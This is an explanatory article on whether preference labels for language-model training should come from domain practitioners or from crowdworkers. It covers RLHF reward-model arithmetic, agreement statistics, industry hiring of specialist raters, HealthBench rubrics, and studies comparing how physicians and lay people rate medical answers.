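# Domain practitioners versus crowdworkers as the source of preference labels

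## What is a preference label, and how does a rater's judgement get into a model?

A preference label records a rater's judgement that one of two model answers to the same prompt is better. Companies that build language models collect many of these labels and use them to train models to give answers like the ones raters chose. Some raters are crowdworkers, whom companies pay per task or per hour and choose without regard to training in the subject. Others are practitioners, who do, or are licensed to do, the work the answer is about, such as clinicians, lawyers, teachers and caseworkers. The two groups can choose differently when they compare the same answers.

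Suppose a man on warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting, asks a chatbot whether he can take ibuprofen for a sore back. Answer A is long and warm. It opens with sympathy, gives the usual dose, recommends taking the tablets with food and adds some stretches, but doesn't mention warfarin. In answer B, the chatbot explains in two sentences that taking ibuprofen with warfarin raises the risk of serious bleeding, so he should not take it unless the clinician who manages his warfarin agrees. Pharmacists look for this kind of drug interaction and would probably choose B. A crowdworker who has never heard of the interaction would have no obvious reason to prefer B, which is curt, to A, which seems kind and thorough. The man himself might enjoy reading A more. Whichever choice is recorded becomes training data, and the usual format doesn't distinguish a pharmacist's label from anyone else's.

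### From a comparison to a trained model

Developers usually use preference labels to train a model through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They first fit a reward model to the labels. The reward model is a language model altered to give any answer a single score. They then train the main model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the procedure behind OpenAI's InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. About 40 contractors worked as labelers. They first wrote good answers to some 13,000 prompts, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them. For about 33,000 prompts, labelers then ranked between four and nine answers that the models had generated. A ranking of four answers yields six pairwise labels, and a ranking of nine yields 36. The team fitted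 a reward model to those labels. In the last stage, the language model answered prompts from a further set of 31,000, the reward model scored each answer, and the training algorithm made high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. The labelers did not read or label these answers, but their earlier rankings determined the scores through the reward model.

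Much of a rater's judgement is lost before it reaches the model. Many labelling interfaces record how strongly a rater prefers an answer, but Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, notes that Anthropic's early work collected ratings on an eight-point scale and still reduced them to a binary signal for the reward model. He also points out that the chosen answer need not be correct, only better than the alternative shown. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that a rater may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong.

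Most reward models rest on a formula from 1952, the Bradley-Terry model. If r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers, then

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B)

where sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability. A gap of zero gives 0.5, a gap of one point gives 0.73 and a gap of two gives 0.88. Fitting means finding the scores that make the recorded labels as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising the average of −log sigmoid(r_chosen − r_rejected). When the reward model already puts the chosen answer two points ahead, that loss is 0.13; when it puts the chosen answer two points behind, the loss is 2.13, and the label pulls much harder on the scores. Only differences count. Adding ten points to every answer would change nothing, so a high score is no certificate of safety or accuracy. It means that raters would tend to choose this answer over the others.

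*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model directly on the labelled pairs without a separate reward model, but still assumes a preference model such as Bradley-Terry. Rubric-based rewards replace pairwise labels with scores from a rubric, a written list of criteria for an answer. An AI judge, which is a language model used in place of a human rater, applies the rubric to each answer.

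*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gave essential criteria a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. In one variant, the reward was the weighted share of criteria that an answer met. Suppose a rubric for the warfarin question had "names the bleeding risk" as essential, "refers him to the clinician who manages his warfarin" as important and "acknowledges the pain" as optional. Answer A would earn 0.3 out of 2.0, or 0.15, and answer B 0.85. Whoever wrote the criteria would have decided how to weigh correctness against warmth before any rater saw the answers. For the paper's medical training data, GPT-4o wrote the criteria from reference answers that served as a proxy for expert supervision.

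### Pooling two groups of raters

Suppose a company collects 100 pairwise labels on the warfarin pair. Eighty come from lay raters, who have no training in the subject and each choose A with probability 0.65. Twenty come from practitioners, who each choose A with probability 0.20. On average, A gets 52 lay votes and 4 practitioner votes, 56 in all. For a single pair, the best-fitting gap is log(p/(1 − p)), the value at which the sigmoid equals the observed rate p.

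| Labels used | Rate for A | Reward gap, r_A − r_B |
|---|---|---|
| 80 lay | 0.65 | +0.62 |
| 20 practitioner | 0.20 | −1.39 |
| All 100 | 0.56 | +0.24 |

The practitioners' preference is much stronger, but the pooled reward still favours the answer that omits the bleeding risk. With these probabilities, practitioners would have to supply more than a third of the labels to reverse the result. Their dissent shrinks the gap, but a hundred raters who all found the two answers nearly equal would produce the same +0.24, so nobody could recover the dissent from the fitted score.

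Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a rater's judgement but is not available to the reward model, and the rater's identity is one of their main examples. They prove that when hidden context is present, standard preference learning ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others. The rule ignores how much the result harms the people who are outvoted. In their illustration, a college-admissions chatbot learns from mostly high-income students to say less about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students. The majority gains a little, and the poorer students lose information they depend on. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes pooling as a social-choice assumption for this reason, and notes that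 DPO makes the same assumption, because removing the reward model does not provide a theory of whose preferences count.

Later stages of training can amplify a slight preference among raters. Rafailov and colleagues give the exact solution to the final stage of RLHF, in which the trained model's probability of an answer is proportional to the starting model's probability multiplied by exp(r/β), where r is the answer's reward and β sets the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. If β is 0.1 and the starting model produces A and B equally often, the pooled gap of +0.24 makes A about eleven times as likely as B. Actual training only approximates this solution, but the model's behaviour still need not match the raters' 56 to 44 split.

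Majority vote, which keeps the most common label among several raters, can have a similar effect. If the company sorted its hundred raters into panels of five, each with four lay raters and one practitioner, A would win about 63% of the panels and the gap would rise from +0.24 to +0.51. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined how reward models handle such splits in two real datasets. Raters diverged on 39% of the pairs in one and 24% in the other, more often because of matters such as style or an unclear prompt than because of error. A reward model fitted to the combined scores of the second dataset put the winner 1.57 points ahead where raters agreed, and 1.34 points ahead where they had strong preferences in opposite directions. The same arithmetic applies to splits between practitioners and lay raters, although the splits in these datasets had other causes.

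The worked example assumes that both groups label the same kind of prompt. If a company instead sends every medication question to pharmacists, the topic indirectly indicates who the rater was, so the reward model can preserve the pharmacists' judgement on those questions. Some methods go further and deliberately keep the groups' judgements separate.

### Measuring agreement

Pooling hides more when raters differ more, and researchers report inter-rater agreement in several ways that are easy to confuse. Raw agreement is the percentage of cases in which two raters give the same judgement. Ouyang and colleagues found 72.6% among the labelers who produced their training data. Raw agreement includes matches that occur by chance. Two people choosing at random between two options would agree half the time, as *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) points out for its own two-way comparisons.

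Cohen's kappa corrects for chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. If raters would agree 50% of the time by chance, the 72.6% agreement that Ouyang and colleagues reported corresponds to a kappa of about 0.45.

Correcting for chance lowers the agreement score most when one judgement is rare. Suppose two clinicians check 100 answers for dangerous advice. Both pass 90, both flag 2, and each flags 4 that the other passes. Raw agreement is 92%. But each clinician passes 94% of the answers, so chance agreement is 0.94 × 0.94 + 0.06 × 0.06, or 0.887, and kappa is (0.92 − 0.887)/(1 − 0.887), about 0.29. The low kappa is more informative than the raw agreement because the clinicians agreed on only two of the ten answers that at least one of them thought dangerous.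 If each had flagged half of the answers, the same 92% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.84. In a study of rare harms, raw agreement alone is therefore little evidence that raters notice the same harms.

For graded judgements there is a weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones. Zhang and colleagues report weighted kappas of 0.268 and 0.389 for their two datasets. Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

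alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Krippendorff's alpha handles any number of raters, missing ratings and different kinds of scale, so it is convenient when each rater sees only part of the data. The intraclass correlation (ICC) suits numerical scores, such as marks from 1 to 5. It is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between answers, rather than from differences between raters or leftover noise. Some versions ignore a rater's consistent strictness, while others count it as disagreement. The ICC is higher for an average of several raters than for one rater alone. It falls when all the answers are about equally good, even if the raters never differ by more than a point. An ICC of 0.6 in one study is not equivalent to a kappa of 0.6 in another.

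None of these figures measures correctness. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, taking the most common label from three labelers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%, because individual mistakes partly cancel out. Combining labels doesn't remove mistakes that come from shared ignorance, so eighty people who have never heard of the warfarin interaction could agree almost perfectly on answer A.

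### What a label expresses, and whose it is

Whether disagreement between raters is a fault depends on what their choices reflect. A choice between A and B can reflect at least three things. The first is knowledge of facts, such as whether taking ibuprofen with warfarin raises the risk of bleeding, which has a correct answer. The second is a professional standard for what a competent practitioner should do with the facts, such as asking about other medicines before recommending a painkiller, or saying which symptoms need urgent care. The third is personal taste, such as a preference for a certain length or warmth. The pharmacist may pick B for its facts while preferring A's tone, but the label records only "B".

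Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, argues that the choice of raters should depend on what they are judging. The right medication dosage is a matter of fact, so a developer should pick raters for their expertise, and agreement among them is a sensible check. Whether a chatbot should sound excited or neutral has no correct answer, and Coyne would leave that mainly to the company that makes it. When the aim is to learn the range of views in a population, he argues that agreement statistics are out of place, since low agreement may accurately reflect people's differences. His scheme has no separate category for professional standards. They come closest to what he calls standards constituted by what a community believes or values, with the profession as the community. They are awkward to label because an outsider cannot settle them by looking up a fact, and a poll of the general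 public would sample the wrong community.

Even raters who share all their principles can disagree about which reply is better. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, imagine a user who feels tired and has trouble concentrating. Accuracy, referral to an expert and reassurance are all desirable in the reply, and raters who rank the three differently choose different replies. The label records only the chosen reply, so it doesn't show how the rater ranked them.

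The word "annotator" also covers people in quite different positions. A practitioner has professional training and, usually, responsibility for real cases. A trained contractor has learned a company's labelling instructions. A crowdworker may have had little training of either kind. The patient, client or learner who needs the answer knows their own circumstances and whether they understood what they read, but may lack the facts to judge it. Studies often group these people together as "human", "expert" or "non-expert". One person can also belong to more than one group, such as a nurse who labels data in the evenings, and a practitioner may rate answers outside their specialty, such as a dermatologist rating an answer about warfarin.

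OpenAI screened the contractors who labeled data for InstructGPT for sensitivity to the preferences of different demographic groups and for skill at spotting harmful output, not for knowledge of medicine or law. The labelers worked from detailed instructions and asked the researchers questions in a shared chat room. Coyne notes that selection also favoured candidates who agreed with the researchers, with a soft cut-off at 75% agreement, so the labels partly reproduce the researchers' preferences. Most of the prompts came from OpenAI's customers, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that what a labeler inferred from a prompt could differ from what the customer intended.

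## How do AI companies collect practitioners' judgements?

OpenAI hired its InstructGPT contractors through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and Scale AI, a data-labeling company. Ouyang and colleagues also hired a second group from the same suppliers, without the screening test, to check whether people who had produced none of the training data would like the model's answers too. Members of this group agreed with one another 77.3% of the time, compared with 72.6% among the screened labelers. Reward models trained on labels from four-fifths of the original team predicted the remaining labelers' choices with 69.6% accuracy, slightly below the 72.4% they achieved for labelers in the training set. Most of the prompts asked for writing, brainstorming or answers to general questions, and on those, one contractor's choices predicted another's fairly well.

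OpenAI at first asked labelers to judge whether an answer was "potentially harmful", but dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how someone would use the answer. The company asked instead about narrower features, such as violent content or insults to a protected group. Practitioners would also have to speculate, though many of them have seen what people do with bad advice.

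OpenAI still looked for general ability when a task required more education. For *WebGPT* (2021), a model that searched the web to answer questions, it hired 56 contractors through Upwork and Surge AI, another labelling company. They usually had at least an undergraduate degree, and five of them supplied about half the data. Each comparison took about ten minutes. The contractors agreed with one another 73% of the time and with the researchers 74% of the time.

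Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic collected about 80% of the data for *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, which pays per task, and the rest through Upwork. Crowdworkers chatted with a model, saw two replies at each turn and chose the more helpful and honest one. In a separate task, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the more harmful reply. The researchers largely let them use their own intuitions about what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, hoping that varied data from a crowd would be as useful as a smaller, more carefully checked set. At one point, however, roughly 20 people accounted for about 80% of the data. Anthropic decided which workers to keep based on the quality and variety of their writing rather than the quality of their labels.

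Anthropic's researchers later compared their own choices with the crowdworkers' and found about 63% agreement, which they called poor. If chance agreement is again 50%, that is a kappa of about 0.26. The nearest equivalent at OpenAI is WebGPT's 74%, since the InstructGPT figures compare labelers with each other. Bai and colleagues had told the crowdworkers that lying isn't helpful, but did not expect them to check many facts. The crowdworkers often preferred replies with web addresses that did not work.

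The reward model could make a similar mistake. In one test, it strongly preferred a fluent explanation of US presidential elections that gave the wrong number of electors over a reply that admitted not knowing. As in the warfarin case, the worse answer looked more helpful to anyone who didn't know the facts. The researchers had written both replies themselves, so the pair was unlike the training data, which may partly explain the error.

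### The turn to specialists

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, made an unusually public switch from generalists to specialists. In September 2025 it dismissed at least 500 of the roughly 1,500 people who labelled data for its chatbot, Grok. Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk’s Startup xAI Is Laying Off 500 Employees*, which draws on reporting by Business Insider, recounts that the company had told staff the night before to take tests in subjects such as coding, finance and medicine. More than 200 finished them by the next morning's deadline. Pavithran, in *Elon Musk’s xAI cuts 500 jobs in Grok shake-up*, quotes the email in which xAI announced that it would favour "specialist AI tutors" and no longer needed most generalists. AI tutor is the company's name for an annotator. The dismissed workers lost access to its systems at once, with pay until their contracts ended or until 30 November.

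The next day xAI promised on X to increase its specialist team tenfold "immediately". The post did not give the team's existing size, so outsiders could not work out the target. In early 2026 the company recruited accountants, finance experts, scientists and comedians. Bloomberg reported on 3 June that xAI had then paused hiring specialists, citing people with knowledge of the matter (Bloomberg Law, *Musk's xAI Pauses Hiring for Specialists to Train Grok Chatbot*, 2026).

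The hiring pause does not seem to have been a return to generalists. Bhowmik (2026), summarising the same Bloomberg report in *Elon Musk’s xAI Reportedly Pauses Hiring For Grok ‘AI Tutors’*, attributes the pause to a recruiting department that could not keep up with applications, and adds that it was not expected to be permanent. Within days, Liang (2026), in *xAI recruits Chinese AI tutors in push into China*, reported new recruitment. The team had hundreds of experts, according to an internal note quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Taps Starlink Staffer to Run Grok Training Team* (2026). By 4 September, xAI was advertising for a humanities tutor (*AI Tutor*, 2026).

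xAI recruits many of these people itself, whereas its rivals rely heavily on contractors from outside firms. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) names Mercor, Surge, Outlier, DataAnnotation and Micro1 among the firms that find professionals for companies such as OpenAI and Meta. Ordinary survey and data-work platforms have changed as well. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that experts now make up 30% of participants on Prolific, a British platform.

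| Work | Advertised pay per hour | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Civil rights attorney | up to $400 | PYMNTS, October 2026 |
| Condensed matter physicist | $170 | PYMNTS, October 2026 |
| Software engineer | up to $120 | PYMNTS, October 2026 |
| xAI tutor, all subjects | $45 to $100 | Entrepreneur, September 2025 |
| xAI tutor, humanities | $35 to $75 | xAI, September 2026 |

The top rates don't reflect what most contractors earn. Mercor pays 30,000 contractors a total of more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). That averages about $133 a day each, which an attorney on $400 an hour would earn in 20 minutes. Most of them must therefore work short hours, earn much lower rates, or both.

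The work is also insecure. According to Bianet, the firms treat highly qualified people as expendable, and the jobs go to professionals facing layoffs, underemployed writers, full-time workers earning extra money in the evenings, and recent graduates with advanced degrees. Some of them practise the profession whose judgement the buyer wants, while others have left it or have studied it but never practised. A buyer who asks only for a degree will get all of these people as "experts".

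### From choosing answers to writing rubrics

Having professionals compare answers is expensive. WebGPT's contractors took ten minutes over each comparison. At that pace, an attorney charging $400 an hour would cost about $67 per label, and each label would directly cover only one pair of answers. If a practitioner instead writes a criterion, such as "names the bleeding risk", an AI judge can apply it to every answer a model gives to the same prompt, in both training and tests. This saving is probably a major reason companies now ask practitioners for rubrics.

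Rubrics also record reasons that a choice of "B" leaves out, so a second practitioner can object to one criterion without redoing the whole judgement. A model answer written by an expert would record some of those reasons too, but a rubric can accept all clinically appropriate replies to a patient, and *MedRealMM* (2026), a Chinese benchmark built from online medical consultations, points out that there may be several.

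Better models are another reason to use practitioners. Bai and colleagues found that their reward model predicted crowdworkers' choices less accurately when both replies had high scores. One of their explanations is that telling two sophisticated answers apart takes more ability. A rater without legal training may see no difference between two polished legal memos, while a lawyer can list what each should contain.

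Writing a usable rubric takes a lot of work. In *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026), 20 clinicians wrote rubrics for clinical notes in 823 cases, with two working independently on each case. The clinicians also picked a best and a worst note, and these preferences were used to test the rubrics. An AI judge scored both notes three times, and a rubric passed only if the best note's lowest score was above the worst note's highest. The clinicians wrote 5,797 rubrics to obtain 1,646 that passed, or about three and a half for every success. When a rubric failed, the test didn't show whether the clinician had left something out or the AI judge had misread it.

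Some projects reduce the labour by having a model write the first draft. For MedRealMM, a language model drafts a rubric from a doctor's original reply, with criteria weighted from −20 to 20. Physicians then point out missing criteria, wrong weights and overlooked dangers, and the model revises the rubric until they have no more changes. This is faster than starting from nothing, but physicians correcting a draft may not think of everything they would have written themselves.

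Other projects assign different tasks to different people. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), the 14 clinicians had separate roles: two set the scope and principles, seven specialists wrote the criteria, three checked the evidence and two settled disputes. Every criterion that made a medical claim had to cite at least one traceable source. Clinicians also declared conflicts of interest, and anyone with a direct conflict over a criterion took no part in the final decision on it. Crowdworkers who chose between two replies on intuition had no comparable safeguards.

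### OpenAI's mental health clinicians

Ordinary labelling would miss some of the conversations where professional judgement matters most. OpenAI estimates that about 0.01% of ChatGPT messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. At that rate, about three of the 33,000 prompts for which InstructGPT's labellers ranked answers would have shown such signs.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes a more targeted effort, which drew on the company's Global Physician Network, a pool of nearly 300 physicians and psychologists. More than 170 of them, all psychiatrists, psychologists or primary care practitioners, wrote ideal answers to mental health prompts, analysed the models' answers, rated the safety of answers from different models, or advised on the general approach.

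The post does not disclose how many clinicians did each job, what OpenAI paid them, or whether it used their ratings to train the model as well as to test it. The ideal answers are demonstrations, like those InstructGPT's labelers wrote, not preference labels. OpenAI also kept control of the standard, because it wrote the guides to desired and undesired behaviour, which it calls taxonomies, and outside experts reviewed them.

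The announcement opens with OpenAI's own estimate, measured against its taxonomies, that 65% to 80% fewer answers fell short of the desired behaviour. The clinicians' ratings showed a smaller improvement.

| Subject | OpenAI's estimate of the fall in recent use | Fall in undesired answers as rated by clinicians | Answers passing OpenAI's automated test, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar symptoms | 65% | 39% | 27%, 92% |
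| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 52% | 77%, 91% |
| Emotional reliance on AI | about 80% | 42% | 50%, 97% |

These columns measure different changes. OpenAI's estimates and automated tests compare the updated GPT-5 with an earlier GPT-5, while the clinicians compared it with GPT-4o, an older model. The clinicians also worked on deliberately difficult conversations, reviewing a little over 1,800 answers in all. So the gap between 39% and 65% doesn't prove that OpenAI's estimate is too high. But the clinicians' figures are the ones that measure what practitioners thought of the new model, and they aren't in the headline.

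The clinicians agreed 71% to 77% of the time on whether an answer was desirable. InstructGPT's contractors agreed about as often on which of two everyday answers was better, although the tasks are too different for a direct comparison. OpenAI treats the clinicians' disagreement as information about where professional opinion differs.

By 2026, some members of the same network were helping to design the system around the model. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) introduces safety summaries, which are short notes that record warning signs from one conversation for use in later ones. Psychiatrists and psychologists advised on when the system should write a summary, how much of the earlier conversation mattered and how long the model should take it into account. Preference labels could not have expressed this advice, because it concerns what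 information the model should have before it answers.

### HealthBench

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, is a public collection of physicians' criteria for judging answers about health. *Medmarks* (2026), a suite of medical tests that includes HealthBench, reports that 262 physicians from 60 countries and 26 specialties wrote rubrics containing 48,562 distinct criteria. HealthBench has 5,000 conversations, so there are about ten criteria for each. The criteria cover accuracy, completeness, communication, attention to context and whether the model followed instructions.

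Each criterion carries between −10 and +10 points. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) sets out the calculation:

score = points for all the criteria that the answer meets / sum of the positive points available

An answer that meets a negative criterion loses points, but the denominator stays the same. Suppose a physician gave the three criteria of the warfarin rubric 10, 7 and 3 points, and took away 9 for recommending ibuprofen without asking about other medicines. Answer B would still score 0.85. Answer A would earn 3 points for its sympathy and lose 9, so its score would fall from 0.15 to −0.30. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* rounds negative scores up to zero.

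Negative criteria, which describe content that an answer should avoid, are common. They made up about 30% of the HealthBench rubric criteria that *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used to grade the AI-written summaries in Google's search results.

Physicians write the criteria, but an AI model normally judges whether an answer meets them. OpenAI used GPT-4.1 as the judge and compared its verdicts with 60,896 grades in which physicians had marked one of 34 widely shared criteria as met or not met. GPT-4.1 scored 0.709 on macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1, penalises both missed and mistaken verdicts, and gives "met" and "not met" equal weight. *Does the Citation Matter?* obtained almost the same result on a sample of the data.

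A grader can only be expected to match physicians about as well as they match each other. On a small set of these cases, *JHealthBench-L* (2026), which adapts HealthBench for Japan, found that AI graders scored about 0.67 against the physicians, who scored 0.728 against one another. But the physicians' grades are weak evidence about any single answer. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) notes that 94.1% of cases had exactly two graders, so most disagreements had no third physician to break the tie.

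The choice of AI judge matters too. In *When Rubrics Fail* (2026), one model answered HealthBench questions, another injected errors, and three strong graders from different model families judged each pair of answers as a win, a tie or a loss. The graders all agreed on only about 38% of pairs, and on 8.8% each gave a different verdict. They used the same physicians' criteria, so the disagreement came from how they applied them.

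*GAPS* (2025) objects to the criteria themselves. HealthBench's physicians set the points without stating why they valued one element over another, and nothing formally links a criterion to the strength of the medical evidence behind it. GAPS generates its rubrics automatically from clinical guidelines. This makes each criterion easier to trace but loses part of what the physicians contributed, because a guideline on bleeding risk won't usually specify how to tell a worried man about it. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* quotes Shah, a researcher on a separate set of medical tests called MedHELM, who considered physician-written rubrics a very good way to grade answers.

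In April 2026, OpenAI released *HealthBench Professional*, a version of HealthBench for clinicians' own work, alongside a free chatbot called ChatGPT for Clinicians. The benchmark covers care consultations, writing and documentation, and medical research. Physicians wrote the conversations, and at least three physicians wrote and revised each rubric over three phases. OpenAI selected examples that were difficult for its current models.

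GPT-5.4 did better on this benchmark than doctors who had unlimited time and internet access, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. *When Rubrics Fail* notes that the benchmark's recommended grader is also GPT-5.4. The model was therefore applying physicians' criteria to its own answers, and any gap in its medical knowledge could affect both the answer and the grade. When the grader and the model under test come from the same developer, *JHealthBench-L* also reports how the model ranks under a second grader.

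OpenAI published both benchmarks as tests. They show in detail what physicians think a good answer should contain, but they don't show what data OpenAI trains its models on or whether practitioners' labels improve a model.

### Lawyers

Lawyers' pay for this work is much easier to find than a description of their tasks. The $400 rate that PYMNTS reports is for attorneys who will "help train next-generation AI systems", which could cover comparing two answers, writing a rubric or drafting a model contract. Bianet lists legal experts among the professionals whom the recruiting firms supply. An xAI manager for training in medicine, law and science left in April 2026, and the company's hiring pause in June covered legal specialists. Bhowmik describes those staff changes but not the lawyers' tasks or instructions.

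HealthBench's criteria are public, so an outsider who disagrees with one can read it and dispute how many points it carries. Outsiders can't do this for legal work when a laboratory publishes neither its rubrics nor its instructions to lawyers. They can't tell from a lawyer's hourly rate whether the lawyer's rubric gave more weight to citing the right statute or to warning a client about a deadline, which country's law it assumed, or whether a second lawyer would have accepted it.

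## What do clinicians reward that lay raters do not?

HealthBench's criteria set out what physicians want from an answer about health. Lay raters might want the same things. Several medical teams have compared the two groups by showing them the same answers, mostly with small panels.

Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) compared physicians' ratings with lay people's in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, as part of a wider test of whether chatbots' explanations reflect how they reach their conclusions. They took 30 questions from r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where people ask doctors medical questions, and asked ChatGPT 5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro for a short reply to each. Five physicians and ten lay people then rated all 90 replies from 1 to 5, without knowing which model had written them.

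| Quality | Rated by | ChatGPT 5 | Claude 4.1 Opus | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Physicians | 4.19 | 3.24 | 2.98 |
| Medical accuracy | Physicians | 4.03 | 3.65 | 3.49 |
| Appropriate urgency | Physicians | 3.97 | 3.50 | 3.43 |
| Potential harm (lower is better) | Physicians | 1.69 | 2.03 | 2.04 |
| Logical consistency | Physicians | 4.10 | 4.06 | 4.02 |
| Trustworthiness | Lay raters | 3.98 | 3.91 | 3.83 |
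| Actionability | Lay raters | 4.36 | 3.87 | 3.65 |
| Ease of understanding | Lay raters | 3.83 | 4.03 | 4.20 |

The physicians rated ChatGPT more than a point above Gemini on completeness and half a point above it on accuracy. The lay raters trusted all three models about equally. On actionability, meaning whether the advice gave clear steps to take, they rated ChatGPT 0.71 points above Gemini and ranked the models in the same order as the physicians did for accuracy. On ease of understanding, they ranked the models in the opposite order. Afolabi and colleagues therefore oversimplify when they conclude that lay ratings were favourable throughout and barely separated the models. A company that hired these ten lay raters could have obtained the physicians' accuracy ranking, its reverse or almost no ranking, depending on what it asked them.

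The researchers also calculated correlations between the two groups' scores across replies. A correlation of 1 means the scores rise and fall together perfectly, 0 means they have no linear relationship, and a negative figure means one tends to fall as the other rises. For ChatGPT, lay people tended to find replies harder to understand when physicians rated them more accurate (−0.37) or more complete (−0.38). Lay trust in ChatGPT's replies was almost unrelated to physicians' ratings for accuracy (0.03), but it tended to rise with their ratings for logical consistency (0.50). For Gemini, lay trust was more strongly correlated with accuracy (0.47). For Claude, it was only weakly correlated with accuracy (0.12) and consistency (0.11).

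These figures are uncertain because each rests on 30 replies. The researchers also tested 45 correlations, and eight passed the usual threshold, where about two would pass by chance. The lay raters were about 25 years old on average and half were still studying for a degree, while most of the physicians were residents, some of them in fields such as radiology. Averaged scores had an ICC of 0.49 for panels of five physicians and 0.50 for panels of ten lay raters. This implies an ICC of roughly 0.16 for a single physician and 0.09 for a single lay rater, so one person's score from either group is unreliable.

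The two groups also answered different questions. Only physicians scored accuracy, and only lay people scored trustworthiness, so the gap between lay trust and medical accuracy could come from the raters, the wording of the questions, or both.

### Patients and oncologists on the same messages

In *Application of AI Chatbot in Responding to Asynchronous Text-Based Messages*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked clinicians and lay raters at least one of the same questions, about empathy. Working at hospitals in China, they collected 4,257 text consultations between cancer patients and 17 oncologists and gave GPT-4 the patient's messages from each. Three other oncologists and 20 people in treatment for cancer then judged the doctors' and the chatbot's replies in random order. Patients wanted something explained, such as a headache or a scan result, in 2,364 of the consultations, and help with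 a decision, such as which treatment to have, in the other 1,893.

For explanations, the oncologists rated 97.3% of the chatbot's replies fully complete, compared with 93.6% of the doctors', and their ratings of accuracy and safety did not differ significantly between the two. The patients' ratings of completeness and trustworthiness did not differ significantly either. For decisions, the oncologists rated 96.9% of the chatbot's replies fully accurate, compared with 98.0% of the doctors'. They judged that errors in 3.1% of the chatbot's replies and 2.0% of the doctors' could lead to harm. But the patients rated only 50.7% of the chatbot's replies at least moderately trustworthy, compared with 93.3% of the doctors'.

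On the more serious questions, the lay raters were far stricter than the practitioners. They can't have been reacting to the chatbot's usual advice to see a professional, because the researchers had removed it. Perhaps the chatbot described the options correctly but didn't help the patient choose between them. That might satisfy an oncologist checking for errors but not a patient who had asked what to do, though the researchers did not test this. The scales also differed. The oncologists rated accuracy on a three-point scale and gave nearly every reply the top grade, while the patients rated trustworthiness on a five-point scale.

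Both panels rated empathy on the same five-point scale, and they came to opposite conclusions.

| Replies rated "great" or "excellent" for empathy | Doctors' replies | Chatbot's replies |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations, rated by oncologists | 6% | 76% |
| Explanations, rated by patients | 62% | 57% |
| Decisions, rated by oncologists | 30% | 47% |
| Decisions, rated by patients | 70% | 17% |

The oncologists may have looked for sympathetic phrases, which chatbots produce readily, and the patients for signs that somebody had understood their situation. Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025), in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?*, cite earlier research in which lay people tended to define a clinician's empathy by the overall quality of the relationship, while physicians thought more about their own emotional experience. In *Patients' and Clinicians' Perceptions of Clinician-Expressed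 Empathy in Advanced Cancer Consultations* (2020), patients in 41 breast cancer consultations gave their clinicians an average of 85 out of 100 for empathy, while the clinicians gave themselves 62. The two sets of scores were not significantly related. Clinicians' empathy labels are therefore a poor substitute for patients' labels.

### Trust in inaccurate answers

The cancer patients were wary of a chatbot that specialists thought accurate, but other lay raters have trusted inaccurate AI answers. Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues studied such raters in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), published in NEJM AI as *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy* (2025). They took 150 questions from HealthTap, a site where doctors answer the public, and had GPT-3, a much older and weaker model than today's, answer each one. Four physicians judged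 whether the answers were accurate. The researchers then picked 30 AI answers that the physicians considered highly accurate, 30 that they considered less accurate and 30 that doctors had written on the site. In the main experiment, 96 people recruited online each rated ten answers without knowing who had written them.

| Lay rating | AI, high accuracy | AI, low accuracy | Doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
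| Answer is valid | 95% | 87% | 81% |
| Trustworthy (1–5) | 4.26 | 4.06 | 3.85 |
| Complete and satisfactory (1–5) | 4.03 | 3.77 | 3.55 |
| Would follow the advice (1–5) | 4.00 | 3.85 | 3.68 |
| Understood the answer (1–5) | 4.58 | 4.48 | 3.97 |

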